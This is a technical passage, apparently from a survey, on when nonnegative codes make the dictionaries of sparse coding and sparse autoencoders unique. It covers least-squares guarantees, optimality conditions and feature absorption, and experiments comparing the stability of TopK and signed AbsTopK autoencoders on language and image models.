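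An exact antipodal pair violates the condition, because uᵀw and uᵀ(−w) can't both be positive. Adding the same amount to both coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so coefficients of 0.7 and 0 on the pair fit as well as 5.7 and 5. One such pair in a dictionary of 10,000 atoms is enough to make every code non-unique, including the codes of data points that don't need either atom. An l1 penalty would remove the extra 5 from both coefficients, since it increases their sum without improving the fit. The condition can also fail without an antipodal pair, as it does for three atoms in a plane at 120° to one another.

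Any signed problem becomes a nonnegative one if we use the dictionary [W, −W] and store the positive and negative parts of each code in separate entries. Every atom then has an opposite, so nonnegativity does not rule out any signed code. Foucart and Koslicki add a row of ones to this dictionary and fit that row to a target of zero. The squared error in that row is the square of the code's sum, so it acts as an l1 penalty. The extra row also restores the half-space condition, because every atom now has a 1 in that row.

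Large random signed dictionaries usually violate the condition if they have many more atoms than equations. For r atoms with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero, the condition holds with the same probability as getting at most m − 1 heads in r − 1 fair coin tosses. This probability is one half for m = 3 and r = 6, and about 0.05% for m = 10 and r = 40. As the dimensions grow, the condition almost surely fails once there are more than twice as many atoms as equations.

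Wang and colleagues add a row of ones to a dictionary of random zeros and ones, and let m and r grow in a fixed ratio, however small. They prove that the number of active atoms can then grow in proportion to r while the code stays unique, whereas the earlier coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only up to about √r active atoms. The row of ones gives the positive and negative entries of a null vector equal total weight. In a random dictionary, a few entries can't hold half of a null vector's total weight, so it must have many entries of each sign. By the test above, a code with few active atoms is then unique.

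### Least squares without a penalty

Nonnegative least squares (NNLS) minimises ‖x − Wh‖² over all h ≥ 0. If x is exact and has only one nonnegative code, only that code gives zero error, so NNLS returns it without any penalty. The usual algorithm, published by Lawson and Hanson in 1974, starts with no atoms. It repeatedly adds the atom with the largest inner product with the remaining error and refits the chosen atoms, dropping some if their entries would become negative. Foucart and Koslicki point out that this closely resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, a popular method for finding sparse codes, which doesn't have the dropping step.

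Noise usually weakens uniqueness gradually. If an error changes x from (1, 3, 9) to (1, 3, 9.1), the variance becomes 0.1, and the codes (0, 0.05, 0.9, 0.05, 0, 0) and (0.0125, 0, 0.975, 0, 0.0125, 0) both fit exactly. But every atom other than the third adds at least its own weight to the variance, so the total weight of these atoms is at most 0.1. If the error instead gives x = (1, 3, 8.9), the variance would have to be negative, so no nonnegative code fits exactly. NNLS then returns the code for the closest point on the boundary of the atoms' cone. That code is unique and uses at most two atoms.

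Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, show that a strong form of the half-space condition prevents NNLS from overfitting when there are many atoms, even though NNLS has no penalty on large codes. With every atom scaled to length √m, let τ₀ be the length of the shortest weighted average of the atoms, divided by √m. The half-space condition holds exactly when τ₀ > 0.

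We can see the effect by fitting pure noise ε, whose correct code is zero. Let ĥ be the NNLS code and s the sum of its entries.

1. At the best fit, the remaining error is perpendicular to Wĥ, so ‖Wĥ‖² = εᵀWĥ.
2. Wĥ is s times a weighted average of the atoms, so the left side is at least m·τ₀²·s².
3. The right side is at most s times the largest εᵀw_j.
4. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that largest value is at most about σ√(2m log r). Hence s is at most about σ√(2 log r / m) / τ₀².

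The bound grows very slowly with the number of atoms. With 500 equations, 1,000 atoms, σ = 1 and τ₀² = 0.75, the entries sum to at most about 0.22. All the atoms have a component along a common direction. Independent noise mostly lacks this component, so large codes would add it where the data don't contain it.

If the atoms are perpendicular, τ₀² is only 1/r, and NNLS gives a positive entry to about half of the atoms when it fits pure noise. So NNLS needs atoms that are similar to one another, whereas guarantees for l1 methods often require dissimilar atoms. If every pair of atoms has a cosine similarity of at least ρ > 0, then τ₀² is at least ρ. But nearly identical atoms are hard to tell apart, so the similarity can't be too high. Dictionaries with random nonnegative entries can satisfy both requirements.

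### How much noise the guarantee allows

To bound the error in each entry, Slawski and Hein use a second constant, τ_S. It is the distance from the span of the active atoms to the convex hull of the inactive ones, again divided by √m. Without noise, NNLS recovers every code on S exactly when τ_S > 0. With noise, they prove that the entries NNLS gives to inactive atoms sum to at most

4σ√(2 log r / m) / τ_S²

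with probability at least 1 − 4/r, provided the true nonzero entries are large enough.

For the six-atom example with atom 3 active, τ_S is about 0.01, so the bound divides the noise term by roughly 0.0001. A code can therefore be unique for exact data and still have almost no guaranteed tolerance for noise. The margin also shrinks as more atoms become active. If all pairs of atoms have the same cosine similarity, τ_S² falls roughly in proportion to 1/s, where s is now the number of active atoms.

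### A comparison with the lasso

Slawski and Hein compared NNLS with the nonnegative lasso, which adds an l1 penalty to the same squared error. They used 500 equations and dictionaries with entries drawn uniformly between zero and a fixed maximum, so the atoms had cosine similarities of about 0.75. The nonzero entries of the true code lay between about 1 and 2.2, and the noise had standard deviation 1. The table gives the largest error in any entry of the code, averaged over 100 datasets.

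| Atoms | Active atoms | NNLS | Nonnegative lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 2,500 | 125 | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

The lasso's penalty makes almost no difference when few atoms are active, but it makes the estimates worse when many are, partly because it shrinks the correct entries toward zero as well as the wrong ones. The penalty weight came from a formula that uses the true noise level, so a weight tuned to each dataset might have done better.

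NNLS does far better here than its theorem guarantees. For the first row, the idealised value of τ_S² is about 0.01, and the bound on the inactive entries is about 65. The theorem doesn't apply, because it requires true entries larger than that bound. Slawski and Hein acknowledge that their bound is too pessimistic and prove a sharper one for cases where the NNLS code has few nonzero entries.

NNLS usually leaves small positive entries on some inactive atoms, so identifying the active ones requires a threshold. When each method had a suitable threshold, NNLS found the correct set of active atoms more often than the lasso in the harder settings. The lasso never found the correct set without a threshold.

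In a test with overlapping signals, the dictionary held 200 bell-shaped curves measured at 100 points, and the data combined five of them with noise. NNLS reconstructed the signal a little less accurately than the nonnegative lasso and about as well as the ordinary lasso, which allows signed codes. The nonzero entries of the NNLS code clustered around the five true positions, but neighbouring curves were too similar for NNLS to identify the exact ones.

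## What nonnegative codes leave open in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary and its codes together. With the bias b included, it fits

X ≈ WH + b1ᵀ, with H ≥ 0 and every atom of length one,

where 1 is a vector of ones, so each column gets the same b. Apart from the bias, this is the semi-nonnegative factorization that Ding, Li and Jordan described in 2010. An SAE also has more atoms than dimensions, a bias that training can move, and an encoder that must compute each code in a single step.

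### Which earlier guarantees fail

Most of the uniqueness results so far rely on something that an SAE lacks:

| Earlier result | What it needs | What an SAE has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cones, or both factors scattered | a nonnegative dictionary | signed atoms, so no outer cone limits them |
| Minimum volume, or codes that fill a polytope | linearly independent atoms | more atoms than dimensions, so det(WᵀW) = 0 |
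| Pure samples, or counting samples on facets | codes with a known sum, and atoms at the corners of a hull | codes of any size, and a cone that may fill the whole space and have no edges |
| Nonnegative ICA | independent codes, at most one atom per dimension | too many atoms for whitening to separate |
| Zhou and Klindt's energy theorem | exactly as many units as latents | a deliberately wide dictionary |
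| Unique codes for a known dictionary | the half-space condition | possibly an antipodal pair, which violates it |

The cone arguments also depend on the cone's tip being at the origin, but an SAE's bias b moves it. For any nonnegative vector v, subtracting Wv from b and adding v to every code leaves the reconstruction unchanged and keeps the codes nonnegative.

Something other than nonnegativity therefore has to select a solution. In many SAEs this is an l1 penalty, and training minimises

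average of ‖x − b − Wh‖² + 2λ × (sum of the entries of h).

### What the penalty selects

Let the true atoms w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. With the bias fixed at zero and exact reconstruction required, only the penalty distinguishes one dictionary from another.

We saw earlier that requiring only nonnegative codes lets us replace the atoms w₁ and w₂ with 1.25w₁ − 0.25w₂ and 1.25w₂ − 0.25w₁. The new codes have the same sum as the old ones, but the new atoms have length √1.625 ≈ 1.27. When we shrink the atoms to length one, their codes grow by the same factor. The penalty then rises by 27% for every data point, so training would rule out this enlargement.

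Suppose the data contain only the mixtures 0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂ and 0.2w₁ + 0.8w₂. With the true atoms, each code sums to 1. If we place the atoms on the mixtures instead, each code has a single nonzero entry, equal to the length of the data point, √0.68 ≈ 0.82. The wrong atoms therefore have a lower penalty, as they did with Hoyer's penalty. If we let the bias move too, it can sit on one mixture, and a single atom can point from there to the other. The average penalty is then 0.42.

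Pure samples can correct this, and nonnegativity matters here. If the bias is zero again and the data also include some samples of w₁ alone and w₂ alone, atoms on the mixtures can rebuild w₁ only as 4/3 of the first mixture minus 1/3 of the second, which nonnegative codes don't allow. Any two atoms that can rebuild both pure samples need codes that sum to at least 1 for each sample. The sparsity penalty on a mixture is then at least the sum of its true codes, so no exact solution with two atoms has a lower penalty than the true one.

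With signed codes, atoms placed on the mixtures give a penalty of 1.37 for a pure sample and 0.82 for a mixture. Their total penalty is lower than that of the true atoms as long as fewer than about 32% of the samples are pure. Nonnegative codes need only one pure sample of each atom to recover the true atoms.

This advantage depends on exact reconstruction and on having no spare atoms. An SAE can reconstruct rare pure samples inexactly if that reduces the penalty elsewhere. It can also keep the true atoms and use two more for the mixtures, which returns the penalty for each mixture to 0.82.

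TopK limits the number of active atoms but not the size of their codes. With k = 2, the limit is loose enough to allow blending, so the true atoms and the enlarged ones both fit the data exactly and have the same loss. With k = 1, the enlarged atoms leave a squared error of about 0.04 on each pure sample, while the true atoms leave none. But k = 1 is too tight for the 80/20 mixtures. On those samples the true atoms leave an error of 0.04 and atoms placed on the data points leave none, so the limit rewards atoms that represent mixtures.

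### Which atoms can coexist

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the l1 penalty. Dorrell treats the codes as free variables, without an encoder, and assumes nothing about how the data arose.

We can derive the condition for two atoms from the same move as the support test. Let g_d and g_j be the rows of codes for atoms d and j. For any small positive ε,

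w_j g_j + w_d g_d = (w_j + εw_d)g_j + w_d(g_d − εg_j).

This tilts atom j toward atom d and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The effect on the penalty has three parts:

1. The codes of atom d fall by εg_j.
2. If θ is the angle between the atoms, the tilted atom is longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ. Shrinking it to length one raises its codes by that factor. The net saving so far averages ε(1 − cos θ) × mean(g_j).
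3. Where atom d was off, its code is now −εg_j, which is not allowed. We can repair this by adding a constant to all of atom d's codes and subtracting the same multiple of w_d from the bias. The constant has to be ε times the largest g_j among the data points without atom d.

The tilt therefore lowers the penalty unless

largest g_j among the points without d ≥ (1 − cos θ) × mean(g_j).

Tilting the other way gives a second inequality, which holds automatically if both atoms are ever off together. The full condition covers all atoms at once. Some weighted average of the data points where atom d is off must give every other atom j a code of exactly (1 − cos θ) times its mean. In Dorrell's terms, the vector of required values must lie in the convex hull of the suitably scaled codes.

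A hierarchy violates the condition. Suppose one atom is active for every dog and a second, perpendicular atom is active only for labradors. No data point contains the labrador atom without the dog atom, so the left side is zero and the right side is positive. A labrador with codes (1, 1) has a penalty of 2, but a single atom halfway between the two directions represents it with a code of 1.41. The dog atom is then active only for dogs that aren't labradors.

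Researchers call this feature absorption. In feature splitting, several narrow atoms in a larger dictionary replace one broad atom in a small dictionary. Dorrell explains both as ways of turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. So finding either one in an SAE is not evidence that the network itself lacks a general concept of dogs.

Mutually exclusive categories satisfy the condition if their atoms are perpendicular and there are some data points where none is active. They satisfy it for any directions if, for each category, the others are together active at most half the time. Separability also helps. If every atom appears alone somewhere and some data point contains no atoms, it is enough that, for every atom d,

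Σ (1 − cos θ_dj) × mean(g_j) / (code of atom j when alone) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the other atoms j. For perpendicular atoms with typical codes when alone, this means that no more than one other atom is active on average. Data points with several active atoms can still satisfy the full condition, because they enlarge the convex hull.

A related condition limits what the dictionary can leave out. A missing concept can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely enough while each atom is off. A missing labrador direction doesn't meet this condition because it is zero whenever the dog atom is off, so an optimal dog atom would have to include part of that direction.

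### The check on GPT-2

Dorrell tested these conditions on an existing SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of the small language model GPT-2. The test used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages the SAE was trained on. About 3,700 atoms were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the two-atom condition. The tested sets of up to 100 atoms produced no violations either, but that search covered only 25 target atoms.

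The pairwise test is easy to pass. An atom that is active on 0.5% of tokens has a typical active code 200 times its mean over all tokens, and the condition never requires more than twice that mean. One token that contains this atom without the other atom in the pair is therefore enough to pass, even if the code there is only 1% of its typical active size.

The test can still fail on other data. The same SAE produced 22 violating pairs when applied to layer 6 and 146 when applied to layer 4, but none at layers 7 and 9. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations. One atom responded to stray French words in English text, so in French text it was active almost everywhere, including wherever a certain grammatical atom was active. The two atoms had no such hierarchy in the training data.

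An optimal dictionary must meet these conditions, but a dictionary can meet them all without being optimal, and even an optimal one need not contain the network's own concepts. The GPT-2 result shows that the learned atoms are consistent with the training objective, but the wrong atoms in the 80/20 example would be consistent with it too.

### One dimension, two atoms

For data on a line, Dorrell solves the problem completely. The best dictionary needs at most two atoms, and if it needs two, they point in opposite directions. A cluster of unusually large values doesn't need its own atom, because a second atom in the same direction would leave the loss unchanged.

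When λ is small, the penalty is proportional to the average distance of the values from the bias, so the best bias is the median. For the ten values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, a bias of 0 requires only one atom and gives an average code of 1.2. Moving the bias to the median, 1, lowers the average to 1.0 but requires a second atom, pointing the other way, to represent the four zeros. A variable that is active less than half the time has a median of zero, so it gets one atom, while a variable that is active more often gets an antipodal pair.

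This agrees with measurements that Dorrell cites from Gemma 2, a Google language model. Sun and colleagues found antipodal pairs among atoms active on 10% to 50% of data points, and the pairs disappeared when the activation function allowed codes of either sign. In one dimension, an ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the optimal codes, so the result holds for actual SAEs as well as for free codes.

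### One atom per ray

In higher dimensions, the best bias for small λ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. As before, the code with the smallest penalty for a data point uses a single atom, which here points from the bias to the data point. A wide enough dictionary can do this for every data point, using one atom for each ray from the bias that contains data.

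Suppose two perpendicular atoms are independently on or off, each with a code of 1 when on. If each is on half the time, the four possible data points form a square with the bias at its center. The best wide dictionary has four atoms, one pointing to each corner:

±(w₁ + w₂)/√2 and ±(w₁ − w₂)/√2.

Here the best dictionary contains neither true atom. Its average loss is 0.71, compared with 1 for the true atoms with the bias at zero. If each true atom is on only 10% of the time, the bias stays at zero, and the best dictionary contains both true atoms plus one for their combination. The extra atom reduces the average loss only from 0.200 to 0.194. Rare concepts are therefore recovered better, but adding their combinations still lowers the loss of a wide dictionary.

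With larger λ, data points within a distance λ of the bias get a code of zero, so they don't need an atom. A locally optimal dictionary is globally optimal if no data point has a reconstruction error larger than λ. Dorrell also shows that, with N data points, N(N + 1)/2 atoms are enough to make the problem convex in the inner products between codes, so every local optimum is global. For 1,000 data points this is 500,500 atoms, far too many to be practical.

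Unless the data all lie on one line, the geometric median is a single point, so for small λ the smallest dictionary with one atom per ray is essentially unique. That dictionary describes where the data points are, which need not match the concepts that produced them, so avoiding local optima does not guarantee recovering those concepts.

Some concepts do not have separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models arrange concepts such as days of the week and colors along curves and surfaces. An SAE can cover such a shape with atoms in several equally good ways. Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius one centered on the bias. Six evenly spaced atoms reconstruct every point exactly with an average penalty of 1.10, and rotating all six by the same angle changes neither the penalty nor the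 signs of the codes. With four atoms, the average penalty is 1.27, so adding atoms lowers the penalty, but the penalty does not determine where they should go. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity explains part of the disagreement between training runs.

### What a one-step encoder can compute

An encoder assigns exactly one code to each data point, which hides the ambiguity that null vectors create. But the code depends on the learned weights, and another training run may produce a different one. The encoder also limits which codes are possible.

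The best code for one atom generally depends on which others are active. Dorrell shows that an optimal code equals the result of taking the atom's match with the data, subtracting its overlap with the other active atoms, adding an offset, and applying a ReLU. Computing the overlap requires feedback between the codes, which the usual encoder doesn't have.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which nonnegativity doesn't make the code unique. Three atoms lie in a plane at 120° to one another, and the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). Equal amounts of the three atoms cancel, so (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same data point with a lower sparsity penalty. The encoder in the example multiplies the data by Wᵀ and applies a ReLU. It returns (0.3, 0, 0), which doesn't reconstruct the data point.

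Different weights can't fix this for every mixture of two atoms. To recover atom 1's code from its mixtures with atom 2, atom 1's encoder weights must be perpendicular to atom 2, and for its mixtures with atom 3, they must also be perpendicular to atom 3. But atoms 2 and 3 span the plane, so the weights would have to be zero. A single step can recover an atom's code exactly only if the atom lies outside the span of the atoms that vary alongside it.

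If all atoms are perpendicular, the usual encoder can produce the optimal codes, but the dictionary can then have no more atoms than dimensions. Dorrell also mentions dictionaries in which no two atoms have a positive inner product. The 120° example is such a dictionary, and it shows that the atoms must also appear one at a time. These dictionaries can have at most twice as many atoms as dimensions, and the largest one that Bricken and colleagues trained has far more.

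The activation function adds its own assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLU as a projection onto the nonnegative orthant and TopK as a projection onto the part of it with at most k nonzero entries. A ReLU atom is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK atoms compete to be among the k that stay active, which lets TopK separate concepts by angle. Because k is the same for every input, TopK suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different SAEs can find different concepts in the same activations. The choice of encoder therefore helps determine which dictionary is learned, even when all the encoders produce nonnegative codes.

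### When an autoencoder provably recovers the atoms

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, gave an early proof that an autoencoder can approximately recover the true dictionary when the codes are sparse and nonnegative. Their autoencoder has tied weights, so the encoder uses Wᵀ, the transpose of the decoder matrix. The proof assumes that the true atoms are nearly perpendicular and that training starts close to them. A negative encoder offset then filters out small overlaps between atoms, so the ReLU activates exactly the right atoms with high probability. With unlimited data and an offset that shrinks toward zero during training, an approximate form of gradient descent converges to a small neighborhood of the true dictionary.

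In this analysis, nonnegativity lowers the limit on how many atoms can be active. In m dimensions, the theorem allows at most on the order of log² m active atoms when the codes are nonnegative. With signed codes that average zero and a different activation function, it allows about m/log m. This is probably because errors from signed codes tend to cancel, while errors from nonnegative codes can add up. Nguyen and colleagues say the stricter limit may come from their proof technique.

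Another experiment used the simplest case, in which each data point contains one of ten atoms plus noise. Even from a random start, the reconstruction error fell to a low level, but the learned weights didn't match the true atoms. Starting from the principal components of the data gave the same result. The theorem's requirement that the weights start near the true atoms is therefore a serious restriction, since nobody knows the atoms of a language model in advance.

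Cui and colleagues study the best possible solution instead of the training process. Their SAE also has tied weights, with no bias and no l1 penalty. They assume that no two true atoms have a positive inner product. As the probability that any given atom is active approaches zero, the true dictionary becomes optimal. It is the only optimum if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as the data. In this limit, almost every nonzero data point contains a single atom, so the encoder almost never has to separate a mixture.

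Cui and colleagues show that codes can shrink or vanish when several atoms are active. In one example, an antipodal pair of atoms has true codes of 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. No encoder could recover the true codes, because the data contain only the difference between them.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow separate encoder and decoder weights and more general true atoms. Let R be the number of true atoms, and suppose each is active with probability at most q, where Rq ≤ 1. On average, at most one atom is then active per data point. They show that the reconstruction loss is close to

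Σ p_d ‖w_d − W·σ(Ew_d)‖²,

where σ is the activation function and p_d measures how often and how strongly atom d appears alone. The difference is at most (Rq)² times the largest squared error on any data point, so the approximation is good only if Rq is well below one.

If the SAE uses the true atoms in both its encoder and its decoder, this loss is at most (RM)² Σ p_d, where M is the largest inner product between two true atoms. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of Σ p_d, so the bound is informative only when RM is below one. With 1,000 atoms, M would have to be below 0.001.

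The approximate loss is zero whenever the SAE can reconstruct each true atom when it appears alone, and Tang and colleagues point out that some dictionaries do this without containing any true atom. The enlarged atoms from the first cost example do so, even with no spare atoms. An encoder can give the two pure samples the codes (5/6, 1/6) and (1/6, 5/6), up to scale, and a ReLU leaves them unchanged. Dorrell therefore overstates Tang and colleagues' result in saying that only true recovery minimises their loss. An l1 penalty, TopK with k = 1, or tied weights would exclude this solution.

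Training can also stop at a worse solution. In another of their examples, one code responds equally to two perpendicular atoms and the other never activates, so the decoder reconstructs both atoms as their average. A perfect solution exists, but as long as the same atoms activate each code, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some of the learned atoms to known directions, which adds the information missing from the data.

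An overcomplete dictionary can be identifiable without nonnegative codes. Squires and Ravikumar restate a classical result for codes with at most s nonzero entries of either sign. If any 2s atoms are linearly independent and every combination of s atoms occurs with all possible coefficients, the data distribution determines the dictionary up to the order, scale and sign of its atoms. They note that the usual SAE model doesn't require this linear independence and so loses the guarantee, though one can check whether the learned dictionary satisfies it.

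An exact antipodal pair violates that requirement even for s = 1, because w and −w are linearly dependent. In a signed code, the pair is equivalent to one atom with a positive or negative coefficient, but a nonnegative code can represent w and −w as separate concepts, provided the two never appear together.

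## Testing nonnegative against signed codes in trained autoencoders

To test whether signed or nonnegative codes determine the factorization more fully in practice, we can train each kind of SAE several times and compare how closely its runs agree.

### The procedure

1. Train several SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random seed.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every atom of one run and every atom of another. Pair the atoms one to one so that the total similarity is as large as possible, which the Hungarian algorithm does.
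3. Average the similarity over the pairs. This compares the dictionaries.
4. Renumber the second run's atoms to match the first. For each data point, divide the number of atoms active in both runs by the number active in at least one. This compares the codes.
5. Repeat everything with signed codes. A signed atom is equivalent to its negative, so the matching now has to ignore the sign of the cosine.

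The pairing in step 2 has to be one to one. Suppose atom a₁ has similarity 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has similarity 0.85 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Pairing each atom with its nearest neighbor would use b₁ twice. The best one-to-one pairing matches a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for an average similarity of 0.825.

Step 4 is necessary because two runs can learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with four atoms in one plane, which point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, κ) and (κ, 1) for some κ between 0 and 1. One encoder can use the outer pair and another the inner pair, and both produce identical reconstructions. Their proof allows negative codes. Requiring nonnegative codes removes only some of this ambiguity. The point (1, 0) then has only one code, but (1, 1) still has several.

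### What agreement between runs can establish

If training runs produce different dictionaries, those dictionaries can't all be correct. But runs can also agree on a wrong dictionary if the training objective favors it, as minimum volume favors the wrong triangle for the six mixtures with α = 0.7.

Redundant atoms can also inflate the agreement. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) replaces the encoder with an optimizer that solves for each data point's nonnegative code separately. The plainest form of the method gave a dictionary similarity of 0.84 on the image model CLIP, but 9,270 of the 12,288 atoms were near-duplicates. The full method corrects the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes and pushes apart similar atoms that are active together. This left one duplicate and lowered the similarity to 0.78, making the dictionary less stable but more useful.

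Agreement between runs is still informative. Choi and colleagues compared seven methods on 16 kinds of synthetic data with known atoms. Across all these cases, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. Part of this correlation must come from mixing easy and hard data, since most methods score well on both agreement and recovery when the data is easy.

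Low agreement can also come from concepts that form curves, as Bhalla and colleagues point out.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about how stable ordinary SAEs are. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% counts only atoms whose encoder weights also matched, whereas Song and colleagues compared only the atoms themselves and argued in a 2025 position paper that TopK SAEs are stable. Choi and colleagues note that Song's group also found large differences between configurations. In Choi and colleagues' tests on CLIP, about 4,000 of the 12,288 atoms in a ReLU SAE had a similarity above 0.7 across seeds, compared with about 9,000 for their method. An average similarity can hide how many atoms fail to reappear reliably.

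### From TopK to AbsTopK

The most direct comparison of nonnegative and signed codes uses AbsTopK, an activation function that Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) proposed. It keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the encoder outputs (3, −2.5, 1, 0.4) and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5.

Nelson and colleagues trained both versions with the same recipe. Each SAE had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and k = 40. The activations came from layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M and from the image model DINOv2.

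| | Pythia, TopK | Pythia, AbsTopK | DINOv2, TopK | DINOv2, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary similarity | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
| Overlap of active sets | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.519 | 0.524 |
| Difference between codes, relative to their size | 0.492 | 0.212 | 0.442 | 0.424 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.217 | 0.235 |

On Pythia, signed codes made the runs much more alike. Two runs with 40 active atoms each share about 23 atoms at an overlap of 0.398 and about 31 at 0.631. Two random sets of 40 would share fewer than one on average. On DINOv2 the overlap hardly changed, and the table has no error bars, so we can't tell whether the small difference is real.

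A signed dictionary of 4,096 atoms covers 8,192 directions, but this extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the gain. It should also have improved the reconstruction, yet reconstruction error rose by about 7% on Pythia and 8% on DINOv2.

Frequently active atoms may explain why the codes on Pythia improved so much more than the dictionary. Dictionary similarity weights all atoms equally, while the overlap of active sets gives more weight to atoms that are often active, so an atom active on 30% of tokens counts about 30 times as much as an average one. If signed codes mainly stabilize a few very active atoms, the overlap will rise much more than dictionary similarity.

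Nelson and colleagues made two further changes to the signed model that affected stability about as much as the signs did. The first was a penalty that keeps atoms nearly perpendicular when they are active together, an approximate version of the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing. It lowered the overlap on Pythia from 0.631 to 0.526 but raised it on DINOv2 from 0.524 to 0.585. The second was an encoder that refines each code in five steps. It gave the lowest reconstruction errors on both models, 0.148 and 0.191, but also the lowest overlaps, 0.375 and 0.356. Since this encoder can compute better codes, Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimization.

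### Synthetic data with signed codes

In the same study, signed codes had a much larger advantage on synthetic data. With 4,096 random true atoms, changing from TopK to AbsTopK raised the dictionary similarity from 0.606 to 0.935 and the overlap of active sets from 0.113 to 0.487. When the true atoms came in clusters of similar directions, the same change raised the similarity from 0.633 to 0.804. The five-step encoder raised the overlap to 0.997 on the random atoms but had the opposite effect on real activations.

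However, the design of this comparison favors signed models. Nelson and colleagues drew the true codes from a Gaussian distribution and kept the 40 entries with the largest absolute values, so about half of the active entries are negative. A nonnegative SAE would need 8,192 atoms to have one for each direction in the data, but theirs had 4,096. The experiment shows that a nonnegative model does badly when the true codes are signed, but it can't show whether nonnegativity helps when the true codes are nonnegative.

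TopK can do well on the data of Choi and colleagues, where the true codes are nonnegative. When the data had 3,072 equally common true atoms, with an average of 60 active at a time, TopK's atoms had an average similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. This figure measures recovery of the true atoms instead of agreement between runs, and the training also differed, so we can't compare it directly with 0.606. But it suggests that the signs in the data caused much of TopK's trouble in the other experiment.

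With more atoms, TopK failed even on nonnegative data. The similarity between its learned atoms and the true ones fell to 0.81 with 6,144 atoms and 0.18 with 12,288. The method of Choi and colleagues also uses nonnegative codes, and it recovered the atoms almost perfectly in every setting. TopK's failure therefore comes from its encoder and training, not from requiring nonnegative codes. Solving for each code separately after training did not make up for failed training. It raised the correlation between TopK's codes and the true ones from 0.86 to 0.95 with 3,072 atoms, but the correlation stayed at 0.02 with 12,288.

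### Do concepts have two sides?

Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts are naturally two-sided, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A nonnegative SAE must split such a concept between two atoms or lose one side of it. They compared pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used "man" and the other "woman", and found an AbsTopK atom whose code was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

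They also compared TopK and AbsTopK on six benchmark tasks at two layers in each of four language models. By our count of their table, AbsTopK scored higher in 41 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in six. These tasks measure how useful the atoms are for detecting and changing concepts, not whether another run would find the same atoms.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found more evidence for two-sided directions in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which studied atoms active on more than 10% of tokens. For each atom, they multiplied its decoder similarity to every other atom by the corresponding encoder similarity and took the largest product. Two exactly opposite atoms score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical atoms would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues didn't find any. Most atoms active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK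 and for JumpReLU, another nonnegative activation function, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma models.

To check whether training had created these atoms, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace they span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense atoms. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary atoms didn't have this effect. The dense directions are therefore present in the language model's activations, although the split into two atoms comes from the nonnegative codes. Dorrell's analysis of data on a line explains the split.

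For these directions, one signed number is the simpler description, but its positive and negative values need not have opposite meanings. In one text, one atom of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two atoms separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such pairs track which topic is current, whatever the topics are.

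Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether the two sides of an atom belong together. They trained signed SAEs with 16,384 atoms and nonnegative ones with 32,768, at three places in each of two language models. The signed SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well with half as many atoms, and had far fewer atoms that never activated. But reviewers who didn't know which model an atom came from could rarely name an opposition between its two sides, whether it came from a signed SAE or any other type tested.

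A signed atom can save space by combining two unrelated concepts that happen to lie on the same line. A nonnegative SAE would keep them apart, making each atom easier to interpret. But Wieciech and colleagues found that a single signed atom could steer the model's behavior in both directions, while a pair of supposedly opposite nonnegative atoms could not. The two directions of a signed atom may therefore act as opposites inside the network even when people can't describe how they are opposed.

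### What a zero means

A zero in a nonnegative code means that a concept is absent, but in a signed code it can also mean a midpoint between two concepts. This difference matters when people edit a model by setting codes to zero.

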